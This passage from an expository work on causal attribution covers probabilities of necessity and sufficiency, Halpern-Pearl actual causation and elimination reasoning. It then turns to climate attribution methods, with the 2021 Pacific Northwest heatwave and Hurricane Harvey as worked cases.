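Here that is −13 + 14, which is again 1. Because B is often tiny, a small amount of confounding can produce a large error. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers and left out sampling error, and with real data the match would rarely be so exact. Their example still shows that a trial can give the wrong answer about one patient even when it gets the average effect right.

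For a survivor who has never taken the drug, the risk from starting it is the probability of sufficiency, which the combined data place between 0.2 and 3.1 per cent. This differs from both the 0.2 per cent risk seen among users and the 1.6 per cent risk in the trial.

Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024) point out in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* that when attribution relies on observations alone, a factor the analyst left out may be driving both the supposed cause and the event. Climate scientists avoid much of this problem when they use a simulator, because they set the cause themselves, but the attribution then depends on the simulator being accurate.

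The probability ratio and the FAR can also be poor guides to necessity when a cause produces some failures and prevents others. For the toughened glass jug, the ratio is below 1 and the FAR is negative, yet when such a jug shatters on its own, the toughening may well have been necessary. Severe thunderstorms could be similar, since warming both favours and hinders them and so might cause some and prevent others. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the ratio would be 1 and the FAR would be 0, but the probability of necessity for any particular storm could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

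This also affects a rule that courts have often used, under which an exposure must at least double the risk to be held responsible. Doubling the risk gives a FAR of 0.5, which seems to match the legal standard of "more probable than not". Tian and Pearl show that the rule is cautious. Without confounding, a risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above 0.5, but the probability can also exceed 0.5 at a lower ratio if the exposure sometimes prevents the harm.

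Data can sometimes refute the no-prevention assumption but can't prove it. If a drug never prevents death, the death rate in a population where some people take it must lie between the rate if nobody did and the rate if everybody did. The lawsuit's data pass this test, since 15 deaths per 1,000 lies between 14 and 16, but a drug that saved a few patients and killed a few more could also pass. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) offers more precise ways to estimate both probabilities, but these methods still require either no prevention or a particular kind of statistical independence. According to the paper's conclusion, both assumptions may fail in practice.

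### Backup causes and duplicate causes

The probability of necessity builds on the legal "but-for" test, under which something counts as a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Even with perfect knowledge, this test sometimes gives an answer that almost nobody accepts.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes one such case, which involves a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test and has a probability of necessity of 0, even though it broke the bottle.

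In another case, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match there, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the lightning or without the match, so by this test neither is a cause, and the fire is left without one. An engineer would have the same problem when re-running an AI agent that had failed after receiving two malicious instructions, each enough to produce the failure. Deleting only one of them would change nothing. The two effects here sum to 0, while those of Shah's two wrong steps, which were both needed, summed to about 2.

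Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, repair the test by letting the investigator hold some variables fixed. The investigator first writes down the relevant variables and an equation for how each depends on the others. A factor is an *actual cause* if it meets three conditions. First, the factor and the event both occurred. Second, changing the factor would have changed the event, perhaps with some other variables held at chosen values. Third, no part of the cause is superfluous, which rules out "dropping a match and sneezing" as the cause of a fire. It is difficult to decide which variables the investigator may hold fixed, and at what values, and Halpern and Pearl have revised that rule more than once.

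Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest. It lets the investigator freeze variables only at the values they actually had. In the bottle example, the variables include whether each child throws and whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the investigator freezes that fact and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables are frozen, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when his throw is removed.

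The versions disagree about the forest fire, though both answers are better than concluding that neither the lightning nor the match was a cause. The earlier versions let the investigator suppose that the arsonist had dropped no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same argument so is the match. The 2015 version does not allow this supposition, because the arsonist did drop a match. In that version, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of it.

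The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern discusses an engineer who switches a train from the left-hand track to the right-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If separate variables record whether it took the left track and whether it took the right, the investigator can hold "not on the left track" fixed and suppose that the engineer left the switch alone. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause, even though the railway is the same. Halpern would dismiss this verdict because it relies on an abnormal situation, in which the switch points left but the train is on neither track.

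Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence an advantage, since it makes people argue openly about which description of the world is better. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) accepts that it makes judgements of actual causation subjective. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that the two main theories in this tradition break a principle that any sound account of backup and duplicate causes should respect. Investigators should say which variables their analysis included, because someone with a different list could reach a different verdict from the same facts.

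These definitions give only a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(k+1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. The lightning scores 1/2, because only the match would have to be removed. In an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, seven of the winner's voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each of the winner's voters scores 1/8. This number measures how far a factor was from making the difference, so the lightning's 1/2 doesn't mean there is a 50 per cent chance that it caused the fire.

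Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, combine actual causation with Pearl's probabilities. Their running example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, whose credit is bad. She would still have been rejected if she were a man, because she would have failed the credit check, or if she had good credit, because she would still have been a woman. The but-for test therefore identifies neither her sex nor her credit as a cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, which identifies her sex as the cause.

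Searching every possible combination of variables for such a fact soon becomes unmanageable. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample combinations and average over them, which also turns the verdict into a score. On a small artificial system, the scores matched the expected verdicts in all ten checks. But the average depends on weights that the analyst chooses, and sampling can miss a rare combination that matters. The method also requires a causal model that can simulate what would have happened otherwise. Someone can write down such a model for a bank's lending rule, but an investigator studying a neural network usually has to learn the model from data. As Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge, many different mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.

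### Attribution by elimination

Investigators often have no good estimate of P1 or P0. They list the possible causes and exclude them until one is left. How confident they should be in that cause depends heavily on how likely it is that the real cause is something nobody thought of, a possibility the list may omit.

Suppose that before looking at the evidence, investigators of a failure give three named causes a probability of 0.3 each and leave 0.1 for unlisted causes. They then rule out two of the three with certainty. Bayes' rule rescales the remaining probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, so that they add up to 1, which gives the remaining named cause a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the investigators had instead left 0.3 for unlisted causes and divided the other 0.7 equally, that cause would have started at 0.23 and ended at 0.23/0.53, or 0.44. Whether the same test results make the remaining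 named cause more likely than not therefore depends on how much probability the investigators first gave to unlisted causes.

In general, if the survivor starts with probability p and the unlisted causes with probability u, the survivor ends with probability p/(p + u), because exclusion raises both by the same factor. In the first example, the survivor is three times as probable as the unlisted causes both before and after the tests. To be 95 per cent sure of a survivor by elimination alone, starting with three equally likely named causes, investigators would have to give everything unlisted a starting probability of less than 2 per cent, which few investigators of a complex system could justify.

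Direct evidence for the surviving cause helps far more. Suppose the wreckage contains a mark that is ten times as likely under the surviving cause as under an unlisted one. The 0.75 then rises to 0.97 and the 0.44 to 0.89, so the choice of starting probabilities matters much less.

The calculation favors elimination through two assumptions. The first is that each exclusion is certain. The 0.75 drops to 0.65 if the evidence against each excluded cause would still turn up one time in ten when that cause was to blame, and always when it wasn't. The second is that only one of the causes can be right. The cold and the scratch both contributed to the cracked jug, so finding the scratch wouldn't justify excluding the cold. Investigators who suspect a combination of causes have to list it as a separate possibility.

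People also tend to assign too little probability to causes that aren't listed. Engineers often set out possible causes in a *fault tree*, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a final branch for "all other problems". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how the layout of such a tree affects people's estimates, using one for a car that fails to start. Removing branches from a tree should shift their probability to "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, report that the probability does not fully move there, so people who see a shorter list become too confident in the causes on it.

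Assigning a probability of 0.1 to unlisted causes might be defensible for a bridge collapse, where investigators can list the possible causes using design drawings and a long history of earlier collapses. For a neural network, that figure would need a good argument. Without one, the last remaining candidate can still have a probability below 0.5, even after investigators carefully rule out the others.

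## What observational records can show

Investigators can estimate both P1 and P0 from weather records alone, because the early years of a long record come from a cooler climate than the recent ones. But the events they study are rare. A heat wave with a 1 in 200 chance each year is more likely than not to be missing from a century of readings, so they have to extrapolate from milder years.

### From a record to a ratio

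World Weather Attribution, an international group of climate scientists, has used much the same procedure for dozens of disasters since 2015. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets it out in eight steps. The early steps rely on records, and the later ones add simulators.

The investigators first define the event as a quantity and a threshold. The quantity might be the temperature on the hottest afternoon of the year, averaged over a region, and the threshold 41°C. They consider all events at least that extreme, because the probability of an exact repeat of any one heat wave is close to zero.

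They then fit a curve to the highest value from each year. Such maxima tend towards one family of curves, the *generalised extreme value* (GEV) distribution, whatever the distribution of the daily values. It gives the probability that a year's maximum will be no higher than x:

exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The curve has three parameters:

- The location, μ, is roughly the hottest temperature of an ordinary year.
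- The scale, σ, measures how much that temperature varies from year to year.
- The shape, ξ, sets how quickly very high values become rare. When it is negative, as it usually is for heat, the curve has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ and gives anything hotter a probability of zero.

The investigators let the location shift with the global mean temperature T, averaged over four years, so that μ = μ0 + αT, where α is the number of degrees local extremes rise for each degree of global warming. T is called a *covariate* because it is used to explain changes in the curve. A computer then searches for the values of μ0, α, σ and ξ that make the observed record most probable.

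Suppose the fit gives a location of 35°C today, a scale of 2°C, a shape of −0.2 and an α of 1.5, and that the world was 1.2°C cooler in 1900. The location in 1900 would then be 1.8°C lower, at 33.2°C. By the formula, the chance of reaching 41°C in a given year was 1 in 1,940 in 1900 and is 1 in 98 now. The *return period*, the inverse of the yearly probability, has fallen from 1,940 years to 98, and the probability ratio is about 20.

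To put an interval around the ratio, investigators draw years at random from the record, allowing repeats, until they have a new record of the same length. They refit the curve, recompute the ratio, and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of the ratios.

The ratio is very sensitive to the shape. If the shape in this example were −0.1 and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would be about 4. But because the fit moves the whole curve by the same amount, a heat wave of any given rarity is 1.8°C hotter than it was in 1900, whatever the shape.

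### Why a trend is not yet an attribution

A positive α means that local extremes rose along with global temperature, but it doesn't establish that warming caused the rise. Global temperature has mostly risen over the past century, so α can include the effect of almost anything else that changed steadily over the same period. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of irrigation, which cools heat waves in India, and rougher land surfaces, which appear to have weakened European wind storms.

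Sometimes an apparent trend comes from changes in the measurements. The temperature record from Bikaner, India, lacks about 30 per cent of its readings in the 1970s but is almost complete in recent years. An extreme is therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be recorded now as it was then, even if the weather hasn't changed.

Investigators can use global temperature as a proxy for human influence only if they know that people caused most of its rise, which is well established, that no other local influence changed in step with it, and that nothing else affected both global temperature and the local extremes. Otherwise the fit suffers from confounding, the same problem that misled the manufacturer in Mr A's case. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years, is an obvious possible confounder because it slightly warms the globe and can make extremes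 in some regions much hotter.

### Two tests on simulated climates

In *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*, Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman tested whether natural swings of this kind could make the method give a false result. They took an 1,800-year simulation in which greenhouse gases stayed at their 1850 level, so none of its trends came from human influence. They cut it into 18 stretches, each about as long as the real record, and fitted the curve to each one.

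For heat in south-eastern Australia, nearly every stretch gave a large positive α, with a median of 4.9°C per degree of global warming, compared with 1.1°C for Siberian heat. Sherman and colleagues think El Niño or similar swings probably produced the Australian result by warming Australian extremes about five times as much as the globe. Averaging global temperature over four years is meant to remove El Niño, but 63 per cent of the variation in one El Niño index occurs over longer periods.

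The 4.9 doesn't measure the error in a real attribution, because it comes from a simulation in which only natural swings move global temperature. In the real world, greenhouse gases have moved it far more than natural swings have since 1900. When Sherman and colleagues fitted the curve to 35 simulations that included human emissions, the median for Australia was 0.4. They suspect that the estimate from the real Australian record, about 2, is too high. Their test shows that a positive α isn't proof of human influence, but not how far natural swings distort any published ratio.

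They recommend adding El Niño and other natural swings to the fit as covariates, and testing the method on simulations with and without human emissions before trusting it on a real record. They also want investigators to report the uncertainty in α and check whether the data justify including it. The check compares how well the curve fits with and without α, allowing for the improvement that an extra parameter always brings. The result can be hard to interpret. For Australia, α passed on the real record but failed in 30 of the 35 simulations, and Sherman and colleagues conclude that the data don't justify including it.

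Using greenhouse gas levels instead of global temperature as the covariate would remove the false trend, because the gases were constant in the simulation. But investigators would then have to allow for the delay between emissions and warming.

Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023) ran a second test, of the return periods, in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*. They pooled dozens of runs of the same simulator, which gave them enough data to estimate precisely the temperature that it reaches once in 100 years. They then fitted the curve to only 71 years from a single run. The short records tended to put the 100-year temperature too low, which made rare heat waves look rarer than they were. The bias disappears in larger samples, but rapid warming makes it worse.

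The main source of the bias is the shape parameter, which the usual fitting method tends to make too negative. In the worked example, this also inflates the probability ratio. The abstract of the same work, *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?* (2023), reports that Bayesian fitting, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the parameters, partly corrects the bias. It also warns against the common intervals that extend equally far above and below the estimate, because the uncertainty is lopsided.

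### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, temperatures on the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada rose 16 to 20°C above normal for the time of year. The village of Lytton, in British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, a Canadian record. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) cite estimates of 619 excess deaths in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

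In the worked example, the curve's upper limit is 45°C today and was 43.2°C in 1900. A temperature of 44°C is therefore possible now but was not then, which makes the ratio of the two probabilities infinite. At 46°C both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. The second case occurred in the Pacific Northwest. When researchers fitted the curve to records from before 2021, the upper limit was below the temperatures that people had just measured, so the fitted curve gave zero probability to an event that had already happened.

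Philip and colleagues dealt with this by including 2021 in the fit, which raised the limit. They then estimated the heatwave's return period at very roughly 1,000 years. Combining records with simulators, they found that the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming, and that an equally rare heatwave would have been about 2°C cooler. They assumed that the heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier ones and warned that its true rarity was hard to state with confidence.

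That assumption is doubtful. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, cite an analysis by Bercos-Hickey and colleagues in which including 2021 made the curve fit noticeably worse at many stations. There are also physical reasons for doubt. The air had gained heat from clouds and rain over the Pacific several days before it sank over the region and warmed further. According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), past heat waves had similar ingredients, but several of those ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021.

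Zhang and colleagues left 2021 out and tried to improve the fit instead. They used records from 438 stations for 1950 to 2020, with greenhouse gases as the covariate for human influence. They then added more information in stages and counted how many stations exceeded their estimated limits in 2021.

| What the fit took into account | Stations above the limit in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases, each station on its own | Over 38% |
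| Also drought, El Niño and urban growth | Over 28% |
| Also the similar climates of nearby stations | 10.3% |
| Also that one heat wave hits many stations at once | 3.4% |

Even at the remaining 3.4 per cent of stations, the 2021 temperature was within the uncertainty range for the limit. Much of the "impossibility" therefore came from treating each station in isolation. But Zhang and colleagues designed this fit after the heatwave had exposed the failure of simpler ones. They also gave it the average drought index for the summer of 2021, which a forecaster in May 2021 would not have had. The index is calculated partly from temperature, so it includes some effect of the heatwave itself.

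Estimates of how rare the heatwave was still differ by a factor of about a hundred. Zhang and colleagues cite simulations in which heat that far above average occurs about once in 100,000 years, while Philip and colleagues estimated about once in 1,000 years. Estimates of how much hotter warming made it are much closer, at about 1°C from Bercos-Hickey and colleagues and 2°C from Philip and colleagues. For an event this far outside the record, estimates of how many degrees warming added are more reliable than estimates of how much more likely warming made it.

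### Short and sparse records

Van Oldenborgh and colleagues ask for at least 50 years of observations, and preferably more than 100. Patel and Schneider (2025), in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, examined the minimum record length by simulating a planet covered by ocean. Its climate is the same along each line of latitude, so they could join data from many places into a single record of nearly 13,000 years. Records shorter than 30 years generally underestimated rare extremes, and the bias faded somewhere between 30 and 50 years. Averaging the results from many short records didn't remove the bias, because they tended to err in the same direction.

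Their climate was stable, however. Zeder and colleagues still found a bias with 71 years of data from a warming climate, where the fit must estimate the trend as well as the curve. A 50-year record may therefore be too short for attribution, even if it would be long enough to design a drain in a stable climate.

One remedy is to pool data from several stations. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, researchers combined records from 13 stations along the US Gulf Coast, each with more than 80 years of data, assuming that extreme rain follows the same distribution at all of them. In the pooled record, such rain had become 18 per cent more intense, with an interval of 11 to 25 per cent. But pooling neighbouring sites can introduce its own biases, as El Rafei, Sherwood and colleagues (2023) show in *Biases in Estimating Long‐Term Recurrence Intervals of Extreme Events*.

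Maps that fill the gaps between weather stations can mislead where stations are sparse. One widely used data set shows a trend in India's May temperatures that, in places, is based on hardly any station data. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues found that a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction that combines many kinds of observation with a weather simulator, was more reliable there. The quality of a reanalysis also varies by region.

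### Boundaries drawn after the event

Investigators usually decide what counts as the event after seeing it, and their choice can change how rare it appears. Rain as heavy as Hurricane Harvey's is expected less than once in 9,000 years at any one place on the Gulf Coast, but about once in 800 years somewhere along that coast. Drawing a boundary tightly around the worst-hit area makes an event look extremely rare, partly because similar past storms fell just outside it.

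Averaging over a larger area or a longer period often raises the probability ratio, because it smooths out local weather but not the warming. For the European heat wave of 2003, the average over the whole continent and summer gives a higher ratio than the ten hottest days in a few cities, when the heat did the most harm.

World Weather Attribution tries to limit the choice of definition by matching it to the harm people suffered and asking local experts to check it. For the 2015 drought in Ethiopia, the researchers moved the northern edge of their study area from 14 to 13 degrees north after local experts pointed out the influence of the Red Sea. This approach still leaves room for judgement, so investigators should also publish results for other reasonable boundaries. Philip and colleagues partly did this for the 2021 heatwave and found that 5-day and 10-day averages had trends similar to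 that of the hottest day.

### Which events get studied

Researchers choose an event because it was extreme, which biases the fit even if they draw its boundary perfectly. Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, found that the effect of this selection on the estimated likelihood depends on whether the fit includes the event.

The 2020 heat wave in Siberia shows how much one year can affect an estimate. Sherman and colleagues resampled and refitted the record from the town of Verkhoyansk 5,000 times, and the estimates of α formed two clusters, presumably because only some of the samples contained 2020. Their 95 per cent interval ran from −1.2 to 4.8, which includes zero, meaning no effect. World Weather Attribution's published result implies an interval of about 0.4 to 4.1, which is probably narrower because the group left the record temperature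 out of its resampling. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues now accept including the event if the way it is defined doesn't depend on what happened, as with a temperature series that someone analyses every year anyway. If investigators defined the event to be as unusual as possible, they should leave it out.

Selection also distorts the body of studies, and not only for cold spells. Snowmelt floods used to strike England occasionally in spring, as in 1947. According to van Oldenborgh and colleagues, no attribution study shows that they have become rarer, because no recent flood has prompted one. World Weather Attribution uses fixed triggers, such as at least 100 deaths or a million people affected, to avoid choosing events for their expected result. These triggers reduce the bias but can't remove it, because a disaster that warming prevented will never meet them.

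### Hail, tornadoes and long droughts

Hail and tornadoes strike small areas for a short time, so they can easily miss every weather station. Their records depend heavily on people seeing and reporting them, and a growing population or a new radar can create the same kind of false trend as the missing readings at Bikaner. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues knew of no standard event definitions for either, and note that long, consistent records are often not readily available. Without a reliable yearly maximum, researchers cannot fit the curve.

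Droughts have the opposite problem, because each one covers a wide area and lasts so long that even a good record contains few of them. A 70-year record holds 70 yearly temperature maxima but only 35 separate two-year periods. For the 2019–2021 drought in Madagascar, World Weather Attribution fitted a related four-parameter curve to only 14 values, the driest fifth of the two-year averages since 1951. Many of these overlapped, so they came from about six separate dry spells. The group concluded that climate change played a limited role. Sherman and colleagues argue that so few values could hardly have supported any conclusion. When they used simulations to get 35 times as much data, they still couldn't tell whether α was positive or negative.

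Droughts also tend to do harm only when rainfall is far below average, and the shortfall is usually large compared with any trend. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues rarely find a significant trend in drought records. "Drought" can mean too little rain, dry soil or a shortage of water in reservoirs. Investigators often use rainfall because it has the simplest record, even when heat dried the soil or people drained the reservoirs.

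## What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Investigators can also use what they know about how warming affects the weather, and for some kinds of event that knowledge is much better than the observational record.

Suppose a tally shows that chilled jugs crack more often than warm ones when filled with boiling water. The cold may be responsible, or people may just keep their oldest jugs in the fridge. Someone who knows how heated glass behaves can test this. If the cold is to blame, a chilled jug that warms up slowly before it is filled should survive, however old it is. They can also predict what will happen to a jug from a freezer, even if nobody has tried it. And they know to measure the difference in temperature across the glass, which the tally leaves out.

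### Moisture and circulation

Heavy rain has a mechanism of this kind. The *Clausius–Clapeyron relation*, a result of nineteenth-century thermodynamics, describes how the greatest possible pressure of water vapour, e, rises with the temperature T. The proportional increase per degree is:

(1/e) × de/dT = L/(RT²)

Here L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, R is the gas constant for water vapour, and T is in kelvin. The increase is about 7 per cent per degree at 0°C and 6 per cent at 30°C, roughly the temperature of the Gulf of Mexico when Hurricane Harvey crossed it in August 2017. Storms turn vapour into rain, so they can drop more rain when the air holds more vapour.

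Observations over the Gulf fit this. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative attribution of climate effects on Hurricane Harvey's extreme rainfall in Texas*, report that between 1980 and 2017 the August sea surface warmed by about 0.7°C and the lower atmosphere by 1.4°C, while the water vapour above the Gulf increased by 7.3 per cent. That is about 10 per cent per degree of sea-surface warming, or 5 per cent per degree of atmospheric warming. A new rain gauge or radar could create a false trend in recorded rainfall, but it could not explain the increase in vapour. Natural ocean warming could, so the mechanism rules out some rival explanations but not others.

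The relation also holds at temperatures the Gulf has not yet reached, whereas a curve fitted to past rainfall may not. Partly for this reason, Emanuel (2017) uses a physics-based method in *Assessing the present and future probability of Hurricane Harvey’s rainfall*. Investigators have no comparable law for predicting how a neural network will respond to inputs unlike its training data.

Investigators who can't detect a trend in a rare kind of storm can look for one in the moisture that feeds it. The National Academies accepted this approach in 2016, but added that the result depends more on simulations when the link between the moisture and the storms is weaker.

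The links to warming are much less certain for atmospheric circulation, the pattern of winds and pressure that determines where storms form and go. Climate scientists call the effects of circulation *dynamic* and those of heat and moisture *thermodynamic*. Lloyd and Shepherd (2021) note in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts* that there is no agreed theory of how circulation responds to warming. Harvey did so much damage because it stalled near Houston for days, after nearby areas of high pressure weakened the winds that would have carried it away. Hurricanes in the North Atlantic have moved more slowly since 1949, but Wehner and Sampson (2021) write in *Attributable human-induced changes in the magnitude of flooding* that nobody knows whether warming is the reason, and that Harvey's stall was a different and much rarer event.

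### Hurricane Harvey as a storyline

The *storyline approach* takes the circumstances of an event, including the circulation, as given and examines how the cause altered its severity. It doesn't always need a simulator. After the cold European winter of 2009–10, Cattiaux and colleagues searched 61 years of records for days with similar circulation. According to the National Academies, those earlier days were colder at most weather stations. The circulation made the winter cold, but the same circulation would have made it colder a few decades earlier.

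Wang and colleagues modelled Harvey's rainfall from 26 to 29 August with a regional simulator, using the observed weather at the start of that period and along the edges of the region. The median simulated rainfall over south-east Texas was within 1 per cent of what fell, although the heaviest rain was about 120 kilometres too far south-west. They then subtracted the trends since 1980 from the same weather data and ran the simulator again. Each experiment had 60 runs, with different grid sizes and ways of representing clouds and rain.

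The day-to-day weather pattern that brought Harvey to Texas and stalled it there did not change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the storm would have happened anyway.

Removing the warming of the sea surface alone cut the rain by 3 per cent. Removing the trends in the air cut it by 17 per cent, and removing both cut it by 20 per cent. In the middle half of the runs, removing both cut the rain by between 10 and 35 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe the result as an increase of about 20 per cent due to warming. But if rain falls from 100 to 80 when the warming is removed, the warming raised it from 80 to 100, an increase of 25 per cent.

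Either figure is well above what moisture alone would add. People had warmed the Gulf by about 1°C, which by the Clausius–Clapeyron relation would add 6 to 7 per cent. Wehner and Sampson cite simulations in which warming changed the structure of some storms and added more than that where the rain was already heaviest, as it was over Houston during Harvey. In Wang's simulations, the warming also made the storm stronger. These explanations are plausible but less certain than the extra moisture. Fortune (2017) described heavier hurricane rain as one of the most confident predictions in the field, with debate only about how much heavier and how much of the change had already appeared.

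### Where 20 to 38 per cent comes from

In their account of the 2026 National Academies assessment, Smiley and colleagues report that climate change increased Harvey's rainfall by roughly 20 to 38 per cent. The two ends of this range are best estimates from different studies, which used different methods and covered different areas, so the range is not a margin of error. The table gives the main estimates, including those of Mark Risser and Michael Wehner (2017) as Wehner and Sampson list them.

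| Source | Method | Best estimate of added rain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Weather Attribution | Records and simulators | 15% | 8–19% |
| Wang and colleagues | Storyline simulation | 20% | 13–37% (middle half of runs) |
| Risser and Wehner, large area | Records | 24% | Likely at least 7% |
| Risser and Wehner, small area | Records | 38% | Likely at least 19% |

The first row comes from World Weather Attribution's *Climate change fingerprints confirmed in Hurricane Harvey’s rainfall, August 2017*, and its whole interval lies below 20 per cent. In *Social inequalities in climate change-attributed impacts of Hurricane Harvey*, Smiley, Noy and colleagues (2022) considered seven published figures between 7 and 38 per cent and presented 20 and 38 per cent as the "best estimates". Kevin Smiley, the lead author, served on the 2026 committee.

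The lower end is also an uncertain estimate of human influence. Wang and colleagues removed all the warming since 1980, including some that they think came from slow natural swings in the Atlantic, which raises their figure. They also left in any human-caused warming from before 1980, which lowers it. Nobody can tell from their experiment which effect is larger.

In all four estimates, warming made the rain heavier, but how many homes flooded because of it depends on how much heavier. Smiley and colleagues estimated that 32 per cent of the flooded homes in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, would have stayed dry without climate change if it added 20 per cent to the rain. The share was 13 per cent if it added only 7 per cent, and 51 per cent if it added 38 per cent.

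None of these figures shows whether warming made a storm like Harvey more common. Lloyd and Shepherd separate the two questions by splitting the probability ratio in two:

Ratio for the event = ratio for such rain, given the circulation × ratio for the circulation

If warming doubled the chance of Harvey's rainfall once a hurricane had stalled over Houston but halved the chance of a stall, the effects would cancel and floods like Harvey's would be no more common than before. A storyline study would still correctly report heavier rain, because it estimates only the effect on rainfall once a hurricane has stalled. Heavier rain also does not mean that a disaster would not have happened without warming. In *Forecasted attribution of the human influence on Hurricane Florence*, more than 30 inches of rain could still fall in the simulated cooler world, though totals were generally lower.

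Other researchers estimated the change in frequency directly. World Weather Attribution found that warming had made such rain about three times more likely, with an interval from 1.5 to 5. Emanuel simulated large numbers of hurricanes to estimate the yearly chance of 500 millimetres of rain, averaged over an area, in Texas. He put it at about 1 per cent in 1981–2000 and 18 per cent by 2081–2100 if emissions stayed high. His often-repeated estimate of a sixfold increase by 2017 comes from drawing a straight line between those two periods.

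The answers to the two questions differ by billions of dollars. Frame and colleagues applied an average FAR of 0.75 to a $90 billion loss and attributed about $67 billion to climate change. Wehner and Sampson simulated the flood with and without the rain that climate change added, and attributed about $13 billion. The first method allocates the loss according to the change in risk, while the second estimates the damage from the added rain.

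### Must there be a detected trend?

Advocates of the storyline approach argue that investigators who insist on a detected trend will miss real effects. A study that estimates the full change in probability has to include changes in circulation, which simulators represent with large errors. For an event that depends heavily on circulation, the result may be so uncertain that it is compatible with no effect. Lloyd and Shepherd warn that people may then wrongly read it as evidence that warming played no part. They prefer to start from the thermodynamic effect, which scientists understand well. If there is no theory of how circulation will change, they suggest treating an increase and a decrease as equally likely, so that the known effect determines the conclusion. That could be enough in a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not.

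The weakness is in the circulation term. Nasruddin (2023), in *Methodological Pluralism in Extreme Weather Event Attribution Studies*, reports that some climate scientists think ignoring it gives unrealistic results, because changes in circulation can offset the effects of heat. Treating increases and decreases as equally likely expresses ignorance and doesn't make the possible decrease any smaller. An investigator who always holds the circulation fixed will never discover that warming made a kind of storm rarer by changing its path.

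Lloyd and Shepherd partly accept this, since they want researchers to report the thermodynamic and dynamic parts separately. For example, they cite a study of the 2019 Australian wildfires that found no evidence that climate change had affected the circulation. They then call the explanation for the fires "entirely thermodynamic", but by their own rule, finding no evidence of a change in circulation doesn't show that there wasn't one.

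The National Academies took a middle position in 2016. They said that to attribute a change in an event's probability, investigators should detect a change either in that kind of event or in a closely related variable. Confidence is usually lower if the change appears only in simulations. Harvey's rain meets the weaker condition, a change in a related variable, because the moisture trend is well established, but a claim about stalling hurricanes wouldn't meet it.

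### Can anyone attribute a single event?

Pielke argues in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?* that scientists can't attribute a single weather event to human changes to the atmosphere. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change grows until, after ten days or so, the weather is different everywhere. People have been changing the atmosphere for generations, so a particular hurricane wouldn't have existed on a planet without them. Pielke compares asking how much rain it would have dropped in that world to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married another man. He accepts that scientists can attribute changes in the statistics of weather, but he says that simulating a real hurricane over a cooler sea only tests how sensitive the simulator is to sea temperature.

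Pielke is right about chaos, and right that simulating a planet without people can't show why the hurricane occurred. But the storyline comparison starts from the storm itself. Wang's runs began when Harvey already existed and lasted four days, well within Pielke's ten. They estimate how much rain that storm would have dropped if it had met cooler air and water on 26 August. Similarly, we can say that the cold contributed to a cracked jug without working out whether the tea-maker would have bought the jug in a world without fridges.

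So the dispute depends largely on what someone wants to know. If the simulator is good, the storyline answer can be used to decide how much bigger a city's storm drains should have been for this hurricane, but not to determine whether warming sent a hurricane to Houston. Pielke also quotes the 2016 committee as saying that "definitive attribution of a specific event in a deterministic manner is generally not possible". That rules out certainty, but the committee went on to grade how confidently researchers could attribute specific events.

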